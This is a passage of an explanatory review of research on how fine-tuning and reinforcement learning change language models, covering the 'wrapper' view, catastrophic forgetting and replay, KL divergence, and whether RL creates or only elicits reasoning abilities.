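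The last row is more surprising because that model could already count b's almost perfectly, yet fine-tuning on strings with the cue still cut its accuracy to 19.6% when the cue was missing. This happened only when every fine-tuning string had the cue. When 80% of them did, the model still counted b's with 100% accuracy and a's with 87.4%.

The loss also depended on how long pretraining had lasted. When 10% of the questions were about b's, a model pretrained for 200,000 steps counted b's with 99.9% accuracy, and fine-tuning without the cue left its accuracy on a's at 85.3%. A model pretrained for only 50,000 steps counted a's just as well but b's with 15.8% accuracy, and the same fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on a's to 10.9%. The model that still had to learn to count b's lost far more of its ability to count a's.

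### Looking for the old count inside the model

These scores measure only the models' answers. To test whether a model still counted a's internally, Jain and colleagues first tried deleting parts of it. They used the gradient on the old task to estimate which neurons (here, rows of the weight matrices) contributed most to the error on that task, and set those rows to zero. In models for which counting a's was only weakly relevant, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, most clearly after fine-tuning at a small learning rate. Accuracy on b's fell at the same time.

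Although the researchers needed the right answers to the old task to choose these neurons, setting a few rows to zero can't add a skill, so the machinery for counting a's must have been in the weights that remained. In the compiled models, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by over 60%, but only when the fine-tuning strings had the cue. The researchers also checked that the repaired model still gave a range of answers, since a model can score well above zero by repeating one common number.

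Linear probes gave a similar result. In most settings they recovered the number of a's about as well from the fine-tuned model as from the base model, but they did worse when counting a's was only weakly relevant and the learning rate was medium. A model that had never learned to count a's would have been a useful control, because attention averages over a string and could let a probe read letter frequencies even without that training.

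The researchers also looked at attention in the compiled models. In the original counter, attention went to the a's. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, it still did, whether or not the strings had the cue. At a medium rate, the model began to attend to b's as well, but only when it couldn't rely on the cue. The researchers knew what the attention head was for, so its attention patterns are more informative here than in an ordinary trained model, where they can be a poor guide to what the model uses.

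These results are good evidence that the models trained with the cue were counting a's and adding 1. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning spares abilities in general, because these models still needed the old ability to count a's as part of the new one. Answering legal questions doesn't require chemistry, so the law firm's model could lose its chemistry without giving worse legal answers. The probe results also suggest that an ability survives better when the new task uses it, since the probes read the number of a's more accurately when more of the fine-tuning strings had the cue.

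### Retraining the old ability

The relearning test does not have this weakness, because it also covers models whose new task did not require the old count. Jain and colleagues call their version reverse fine-tuning. They took a model they had fine-tuned to count b's and trained it to count a's again. The control model had learned to count b's in pretraining and was then trained to count a's for the first time.

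The fine-tuned models returned to good performance within 100 to 1,000 steps when the old ability was strongly relevant, and after about 3,000 steps when it was weakly relevant. The control reached perfect accuracy after 4,500 steps, and only at the larger of the two learning rates.

A saving of 1,500 steps out of 4,500 is fairly modest, and on its own it could reflect just a helpful starting point. The fine-tuned models' recovery at the smaller learning rate is stronger evidence. That rate keeps the weights close to where they start, so most of what the models needed must already have been in them.

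The researchers also tried to remove the ability on purpose. They fine-tuned models to answer any question about a's with the number of b's. These models relearned to count a's about as quickly as the others, and probes could still read the number of a's from them. The grammar models regained the ability even after fine-tuning at the largest learning rate, which equalled the average in pretraining. In those that had seen many questions about b's, accuracy on a's had dropped to between 12% and 24%, and retraining at a small rate still restored it.

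### Plot twists in children's stories

Because counting letters is far from ordinary language, Jain and colleagues also tested story-writing models. They used the *TinyStories* dataset, which Eldan and Li (2023) built for training very small models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. In one version, each story follows instructions, which may include features such as dialogue, a bad ending, foreshadowing or a twist. In one mild twist, a gust of wind knocks over a sandcastle that two children have built.

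Jain and colleagues pretrained models with 91 million parameters on these stories and then fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing twists:

- **Filtering.** They removed every story with a twist from the fine-tuning data.
- **Filtering and relabelling.** They also changed the instruction "foreshadowing" to "twist", so that the word now called for something else.
- **Filtering and false instructions.** They also added the instruction "twist" to stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore it.

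They then retrained these models and the control on stories with twists, and used a version of GPT-3.5 to estimate what share of the models' new stories had a twist.

| Fine-tuning method | Learning rate | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | medium | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and false instructions | medium | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
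| Filtering and relabelling | medium | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | small | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and false instructions | small | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Filtering and relabelling | small | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control (no twists in pretraining) | | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Before any retraining, four of the six fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories. Fine-tuning had not suppressed the ability in these models, so their high scores after 30 steps of retraining are weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The other two models are the fair comparison because they started at 12%, the same as the control. A measured 12% probably means a true rate close to zero, since the judge was wrong about 8% of the time. After 30 steps, these two models reached 44% and 56%, while the control reached 31%.

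Each figure is based on perhaps 16 stories, so the counts would be 7 and 9 stories with twists, compared with 5. One of the relabelled models went from 88% down to 50% and back up to 75% during retraining, which gives an idea of how much these figures vary by chance.

The training error is better evidence because it covers every token of the test stories and doesn't depend on a judge. On stories with twists, the error of the fine-tuned models fell within 30 to 300 steps and settled at a level that the control never reached. Something useful for writing twists had therefore survived fine-tuning, even though none of the stories the models were learning to write had a twist. The models that count a's and add 1, by contrast, still needed their old ability during fine-tuning.

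Probes for twists did slightly worse on the fine-tuned models than on the base model, and the drop was larger at the medium learning rate. The fine-tuned models retained most of the information that separated the base model from the control. But recognising a twist in a finished story is easier than writing one, so the probe results support only part of the claim.

### When fine-tuning does more than add a wrapper

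The paper's appendix contains cases in which fine-tuning damaged the old ability, most clearly in the compiled models. After the researchers fine-tuned the compiled counter at the largest learning rate, retraining it at a small rate did not restore its ability to count a's. The ability was still recoverable after fine-tuning at a medium rate.

Another compiled model finds the fifth-largest letter in a string. Its first block sorts the letters and its last block reads off the one in fifth place. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find the letter at a different rank, which requires a change only to the last step. The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate (the figures are for training and testing without a cue):

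| Learning rate | Accuracy on the new task | The old sorting step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.1% | intact |
| 0.001 | 28.5% | distorted |
| 0.01 | 52.6% | distorted |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | distorted |

At the lowest rate, the model kept the sorting step and changed how it read the result, much as the covering view predicts. At the two middle rates, training damaged the sorting without replacing it with anything as good. At the highest rate, the model did the new task almost perfectly even though its sorting was distorted, so it had presumably found another method. The accuracy at the lowest and highest rates would not show a user that only the first model had kept its original mechanism.

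The grammar models show a similar dependence. When questions about b's had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was small, deleting neurons revealed a wrapper whatever share of the strings had the cue. At the largest learning rate, it revealed one only if every string had the cue. When questions about b's had been common, fine-tuning at the largest rate without the cue sometimes produced what the researchers call an inhibitor, a wrapper that blocks the old ability instead of using it. Deleting neurons then only partly restored the ability.

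The conclusion that fine-tuning "rarely" alters capabilities is therefore too broad for the evidence. The experiments support the narrower claim that gentle fine-tuning tends to leave the old mechanisms in place, especially when the new task can use them. Fine-tuning in practice is not always gentle, as Instella-MoE's SFT learning rate suggests, although learning rates are not directly comparable across models. Duration also matters. Luo and colleagues found that representations that outlast the behaviour still erode under much longer fine-tuning.

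Another limit is that the largest model in these experiments had only 91 million parameters, and a model with many billions may store its abilities quite differently. Later researchers have tried to address this by studying larger models. *TuCo* (2025) presents a way to measure the effect of fine-tuning automatically in models with billions of parameters, and others have compared circuits in full-size models before and after fine-tuning.

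### Safety training as a possible wrapper

Developers use fine-tuning to make models safe to release. Jain and colleagues concluded from their results that if fine-tuning mostly adds wrappers, this safety training may also leave the unwanted abilities in place. Someone who later fine-tuned the model for an unrelated purpose could then remove the protection without meaning to. The workshop version of the paper, *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, already included this warning.

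The 2023 experiments involved letter counts and children's stories, so applying their results to safety training was an argument by analogy. Two of the same lead researchers, Jain and Lubana, and their colleagues studied safety training more directly in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024). They found that three common methods changed the weights of small synthetic models only minimally, and they ran related checks on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Minimal changes are expected if safety training only adds a wrapper, but they do not by themselves show that the abilities underneath are intact.

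## The view that fine-tuning overwrites earlier learning

On the overwriting view, the law firm's model answers chemistry questions badly because training on contracts changed weights that its chemistry answers depended on. This is the oldest of the four views. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. French's 1999 article used the now-standard name, catastrophic forgetting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the strongest version of the view, that updates for a new task overwrite the weights that encode the old one, so the knowledge is "destroyed" and only retraining can bring it back. But its formula shows only that error on the old task rises sharply, which could also happen if the model still had the knowledge but could not access it.

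### Why learning one thing changes another

A model with two weights is enough to show how interference works. Its output is the first weight times the first input number, plus the second weight times the second. Suppose the model already gives the right output for an old input, (1, 0), but its output for a new input, (0.6, 0.8), is too low by 1. With a step size of 0.5, one gradient step on the new input changes the weights by:

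step size × error × new input = 0.5 × 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4)

The new output rises by 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, so half the error is gone. But the old output also rises, by 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.3, although it was already right. In general:

change in old output = step size × error × overlap

The overlap is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two inputs, here 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the new input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the old output wouldn't have changed. In a network with many layers, the overlap is between the gradients of the two examples. The rule is then accurate only for small steps.

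If training continues, the new output becomes correct and the old one ends up wrong by 0.6. But the model could have got both right if the first weight had stayed the same and the second had risen by 1.25. Training didn't find that solution because the error was calculated only on the new input.

Palit and colleagues derived the same rule for a small model of factual memory, in which each fact's input has a part common to all facts and a part of its own. The common part moves all the old facts in the same direction. The individual parts overlap only slightly, but they pull each old fact towards the answers of the new facts that most resemble it. These small changes add up and cause the permanent decline that follows the temporary collapse in recall. When the researchers spread the new answers over the same range as the old ones, the temporary collapse disappeared and only slow, steady forgetting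 remained.

### New data that surprises the model

Interference also depends on the size of the error. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved a limit on how much the old-task error can rise in one step:

forgetting in one step ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the average error on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. At small learning rates the first term dominates. The two-weight model behaves the same way. If L is half the squared error, the error is √(2L), so the old output moves by η × √(2L) × overlap. The general formula is based on the worst-case overlap, so it gives an upper limit on forgetting but does not predict how much will occur.

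The riskiest batches are therefore those that the base model finds most surprising, such as new facts or text in a language it barely knows. Some earlier methods reduced forgetting by giving surprising tokens less weight, but these are often the tokens that the model most needs to learn. Prashant and colleagues kept them at full weight and made the learning rate smaller when the error was high:

η = κ / √L

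The constant κ sets the overall pace. This schedule, called FINCH, was tested on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B with three kinds of unfamiliar material: advanced chemistry questions, instructions in Galician, and facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows the results for the invented authors. Forgetting is the average change, in points, on four benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge and following instructions.

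| Method | Qwen3-4B: accuracy on new facts | Qwen3-4B: change on old benchmarks | Llama-3-8B: accuracy on new facts | Llama-3-8B: change on old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | | 52.8% | |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT at a small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| SFT that ignores surprising tokens | 53.8% | +0.6 | 50.8% | −3.4 |
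| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Qwen3-4B's MMLU score fell by 19.6 points when it was trained on facts about invented authors with ordinary SFT, even though none of those facts contradicted what it had already learned. Across all six combinations of model and material, the average loss was about 10 points with ordinary SFT and less than 1 with FINCH, a reduction of 93%. FINCH taught the models about as much, so most of the forgetting came from how the training proceeded and was not necessary for learning the new material. However, the proof covers only the simplest form of gradient descent, and the experiments used a variant of Adam.

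Adam can also damage what a model has learned about words that the new data leaves out. A language model's last matrix has one row for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's output embedding, which helps determine the token's probability. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that forgetting was concentrated in the rows for tokens that the new text rarely contained. In the law firm's model, "benzene" might be one of these tokens. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a tiny constant, so even a very small gradient that makes "benzene" less likely can move its row by nearly a full step.

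Raising that constant for the last matrix alone shrinks these steps. This reduced forgetting by between 39.4% and 67.9% in all seven stable setups, which included models of up to 12 billion parameters. Editing the affected rows after training recovered less than 5%. The small recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning adds a removable wrapper at the output, but it doesn't show that the knowledge in the earlier layers was gone.

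### Replaying old data

In the two-weight example, alternating between the two inputs during training would lead to the solution that gets both right. Researchers call this replay. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) cites evidence that mixing in even a small percentage of pretraining data reduces forgetting in continued pretraining. But most developers keep their pretraining data private, which makes replay harder to use.

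Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, got round this by having the base model write its own replay text before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they penalised any change in the model's predictions on that text. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all outcomes y of P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

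Here P is the base model's probability distribution over the next token, and Q is the fine-tuned model's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. It is large when the fine-tuned model assigns little probability to a token that is likely under the base model. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number.

In one study, researchers first trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. Under ordinary training, each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. When the training also included examples the model had written itself, it forgot nothing. The researchers then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the marker that begins a text, the model produced passages that looked like pretraining data, including the opening of an article on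 Cinderella. Penalising changes in the model's output on such passages almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

The effect of replay depends on how the replayed text is used. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so the researchers also tried text from another model's pretraining data. Penalising changes in Llama's predictions on that text worked equally well, but training Llama to predict the text made forgetting worse than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn that text too.

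Replay can even help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. To match the results with replay, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed from 1.09 times as much of this data for code to 1.87 times as much for instructions.

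Replay helped most when pretraining had included little of the new material. In a related experiment, it stopped helping once 75% of that material had been moved into the first stage of training. Llama 3.1 8B also learned Basque better with replay, which raised its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by 2%. Basque makes up only 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. If old and new learning only competed for the same weights, replay should have slowed the new learning down. Perhaps fine-tuning without replay damages general skills that the new task also needs.

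### Models with no room left

Replay works only if one set of weights can fit both the old and the new data. The two-weight model can fit two different inputs but usually not three. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters would hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes, however much text it is trained on.

They pretrained two models of this size on English and Spanish text, one on about 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. Fine-tuning penalized both models for changing their predictions on text they had generated themselves. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at Spanish only by losing some of its English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much.

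In further tests, longer pretraining made a model of fixed size forget more, and among models with the same pretraining error, larger ones forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target for Spanish but forgot severely. With a strong penalty, the small and heavily trained models still hadn't reached it after 100 passes through the data.

This is the best evidence that some overwriting is unavoidable. If a model has no spare capacity, better prompts or a lower learning rate cannot make room for both languages. The result may matter in practice, because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But most of the models in these experiments had no more than 46 million parameters, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining error without measuring what the models had stored. They also found that replay usually mattered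 far more than model size.

### How far the model moves from its starting point

The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with RL on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare models that were equally good at the new task. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while the SFT models' scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

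Their explanation is that many different models can succeed at a new task, and RL tends to find one close to the base model. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, and the base model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. RL that rewards right answers removes C and scales up A and B in proportion, to 0.86 and 0.14. SFT on examples that all use B would move all the probability to B. Both models are now always right, but KL(new ‖ base) is 0.36 after RL and 2.3 after SFT. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-right model with the smallest KL(new ‖ base).

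To test whether divergence predicts forgetting, researchers needed a task on which they could train a model to completion many times. They pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the network could succeed in many ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

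One study measured the divergence KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) on only the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the network was trained by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%.

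A further experiment makes it less likely that this was a coincidence. The researchers worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence, then trained a network on them by SFT. It forgot even less than the RL networks, so RL was not essential. SFT did as well or better when its examples kept the model close to where it started.

In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation, which is still notable because the measurement used only the new task. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) bounds forgetting using divergence measured on old prompts, which is much closer to measuring the forgetting itself. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why a large shift on the new task should damage old abilities.

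### Training on the model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. The table shows the change on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points. The SFT examples came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| New task | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, RL | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, RL |
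|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

RL differs from SFT in several ways, so Chen and colleagues tested the differences separately. Many RL recipes penalize moving away from the base model, but removing this penalty made little difference in most cases. A simpler RL method that doesn't compare each answer with others to the same prompt learned less but still forgot little. They concluded that RL forgets little mainly because it uses on-policy data, meaning answers that the model being trained has just produced. Shenfeld and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion after finding that training on the model's own answers made a difference, while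 adding wrong answers as negative examples made little.

Training on a model's own answers avoids severe forgetting only if the answers are fairly recent. SFT on correct answers that the model had produced before training still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it did as well on the new task as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. A model usually assigns high probability to its own answers, so Prashant and colleagues' limit may explain part of the benefit, but it can't explain all of it, because the answers written before training were also the model's own.

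On-policy data doesn't fully prevent forgetting. In a simulation with simple probability curves, Chen and colleagues found that RL also began to forget when the new task lay far from anything the model already did. When the starting curve had one peak, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. It forgot less only when the curve had a separate peak that could move towards the new task, a case the researchers consider closer to a real language model.

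Chen and colleagues are less convinced that divergence determines forgetting. They found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across two small models, three training methods and three tasks. A straight line with that correlation explains about 27% of the variation, compared with the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues reported with a curve. Part of the difference comes from pooling the tasks, because divergence was often more than ten times larger on the arithmetic puzzles than on the other two tasks. Within each task, Chen and colleagues' figures give correlations of about 0.75 for following instructions and 0.9 for both the arithmetic puzzles and the third task.

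Those correlations come from only six models per task, and they mostly reflect the gap between RL and SFT. Among the SFT models, more divergence did not reliably mean more forgetting. Other results are also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, again with six models in each comparison. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that divergence tracked forgetting under a method that makes random changes to the weights and keeps what works, but not under RL. Divergence seems to be a useful warning sign of forgetting, but the relationship has not yet been shown to hold in general.

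### The reply from the covering view

Supporters of the covering view can accept nearly all of these results and still deny that the old knowledge is gone. Most of the studies measured only the models' outputs, which cannot show whether fine-tuning erased the knowledge or made it inaccessible.

Some of the largest losses look like changes of habit. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate streets using compass directions and was then tested with "left" and "right". Its accuracy on each step was 80.8% before training, 91.8% after RL and 1.3% after SFT. Lambert writes that SFT destroyed the model's spatial reasoning, but a model that had only learned to always answer with compass directions could score just as badly.

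Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in chat performance. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4 in 41.6% of comparisons on a test of chat responses. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, it won none. The model might have forgotten how to hold a conversation, or it might have been treating every request as a puzzle.

KL divergence predicts forgetting well, but this doesn't show whether fine-tuning overwrites stored knowledge either, because KL divergence also measures outputs. It shows that a large change in behaviour on the new task often goes with a large change on old ones. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, changes inside the network predicted forgetting much less well, whereas one might expect them to predict it at least as well if forgetting were mainly damage to stored knowledge. However, measures of total change could miss damage to a few important weights, and *Mechanistic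 origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that SFT disrupted the base model's circuits more than RL did.

Luo and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial language, and the results partly support both sides. As in their bilingual model, representations outlasted behaviour. Every symbol had several interchangeable written forms, and the fine-tuning text used only half of them. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms but could still interpret them. They lost that ability too, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

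The time until the behaviour disappeared was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time until the representations decayed was proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour lasts 10 times as many steps and the representations 100 times as many. This pattern, together with a test that removed the steady push against the missing forms, suggests that random variation between batches made the representations decay slowly. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values could preserve the representations.

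So overwriting did happen in these models, but long after their answers had changed. A short, gentle fine-tuning run might hide much of what a model learned earlier while erasing very little of it. However, the main experiments used only a narrower range of text that the models already knew, not the surprising new material that caused so much forgetting in Prashant and colleagues' tests. Old knowledge might not last as long when models are trained on such material.

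## The view that post-training creates new abilities

Supervised fine-tuning can give a model new abilities, because the example answers may come from people or models that know more than it does. The dispute is mostly about reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and learns only which of them were right, so it is less obvious where a new ability would come from. On the creation view, RL can still produce one. Programs trained by RL to play Go found their own strategies and beat the best human players, and many researchers expected something similar from language models. On the elicitation view, RL only makes the model more likely to give right answers that it could already give. This is a version of the selection view applied to hard reasoning, whereas the superficial alignment hypothesis was mostly about an assistant's style.

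Most of the experiments use problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code that must pass a set of tests. The model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Counting the problems a model can solve

A model that fails a problem once may succeed on another try, because it picks its words partly at random. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a single answer is right with probability p, then:

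pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of tries has about a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, while a model whose true success rate is zero will never solve it. With enough tries, the measure should distinguish problems that the base model rarely solves from those it cannot solve.

Because a test score is an average over problems, the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10% of tries and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one try, the RL model scores 45% on average and the base model scores 6%. With 256 tries, the base model solves both problems almost every time, while the RL model solves only A.

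Pass@k can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will fail all 256 tries about 77% of the time, so a measured zero doesn't mean the rate is zero. A model can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time.

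### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RL. The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, with similar tests on code and problems with images. The RL models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. During one of the team's own RL runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

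To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25, at least one solution was sound. The code results followed the same pattern, and it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The base model also gave high probability to the RL model's answers, but the researchers checked this on only two problems. Unlike RL, distillation, which is SFT on the written reasoning of a stronger model, produced a model that stayed well ahead of its base model however many tries both had.

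Two papers from autumn 2026 agree with most of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model answered correctly only after a short RL run. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from, which could already write long chains of reasoning. Part of the RL models' gain came from finishing before the token limit. On one group of problems, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.44 and the RL models 0.68. With a limit of about 64,000, the starting models reached 0.80.

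Where the starting models already had enough room, RL mainly made them right more often. Problems that a starting model had failed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 points to the score on any test set, after subtracting the reverse cases. Shan Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. After more tries by the starting model and a closer reading of the answers, 3.5% of them still counted as solved only by the RL model.

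### A few tokens in each answer

If RL draws on what the base model can already do, its effect on any one answer might be small. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, describe it as "sparse policy selection". They compared four RL models with the base models they came from, at every token of the base models' answers. The RL model preferred a different token at only 1% to 4% of positions, usually where the base model was unsure how to continue. Its choice was nearly always among the base model's five most probable tokens. (The text says that there were no exceptions, but the paper's own figures show some, at up to 0.12% of positions.)

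The researchers then let the base model write and swapped in the RL model's token wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy matched the RL model's exactly, but this was almost bound to happen because both models always chose their top token, so the patched answer was in effect the RL model's own. The researchers also developed a training method that needs less compute, and its results are more informative. It uses no RL and trains only at uncertain positions, on right and wrong answers that the base model wrote beforehand. With tens of problems and minutes on a single GPU, it matched or beat full RL on mathematics.

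In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer version of the swapping test on 120 AIME problems. Their hybrid used the RL model's token when the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, about 4% of the time, and otherwise sampled from the base model. It recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a separate, larger run.

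| Qwen3-4B | 1 try | 16 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The first two rows repeat the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. The third complicates it, because the hybrid solved more problems in 256 tries than the RL model did. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain, since the margin of error includes zero. RL had evidently taught the RL model useful choices that didn't show up in its own pass@256 score, perhaps because its answers had become less varied.

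Some of the gain was superficial. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model always did, recovered 35% of it. But when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at fixed places, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The RL model also wrote "Wait" often, so the word's placement probably made the difference.

A small share of tokens can still make a large difference. The hybrid's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the base model's length, and 4% of that is roughly 250 choices. Even with only five options each, 250 choices allow an enormous number of different solutions. The finding that RL picks from the base model's top five tokens is therefore compatible with quite new lines of reasoning.

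### Steering the base model from inside

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether a base model can already carry out the separate steps of reasoning. They used a reasoning model's internal activations to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they trained a vector (a list of numbers) that makes the base model more likely to write such a sentence when it is added to the model's activations.

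The base model then answered questions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which steering vector to add. The table shows the percentage of the accuracy gap between the two models that steering closed. A negative figure means that steering made the base model less accurate.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other competition problems |
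|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | distillation | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| R1-Distill 8B | distillation | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| R1-Distill 14B | distillation | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill 32B | distillation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
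| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The average was about 76% for the four RL models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, which matches the average of the last five rows. Without QwQ-32B, which also had RL, that average is 8.5%. The comparison is cleanest at 32 billion parameters, where the RL model and the distilled model started from the same base model and scored about equally well. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, and that distillation changes the steps themselves.

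Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering, so the directions clearly matter. But the hybrid also relied on the reasoning model, which selected every intervention and whose next tokens the researchers had trained the vectors to reproduce. On harder problems, steering closed only about half of the gap for the two larger RL models. The rest could be new learning or something that a handful of vectors cannot capture. The researchers acknowledge that the low figures for distillation could likewise reflect a weakness of their method.

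A study of one of the distilled models suggests what may have been missing there. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model drops one approach and tries another. They ran the reasoning model's texts through its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged the base model's activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They then subtracted the overall average activation to get a direction in the base model's activations.

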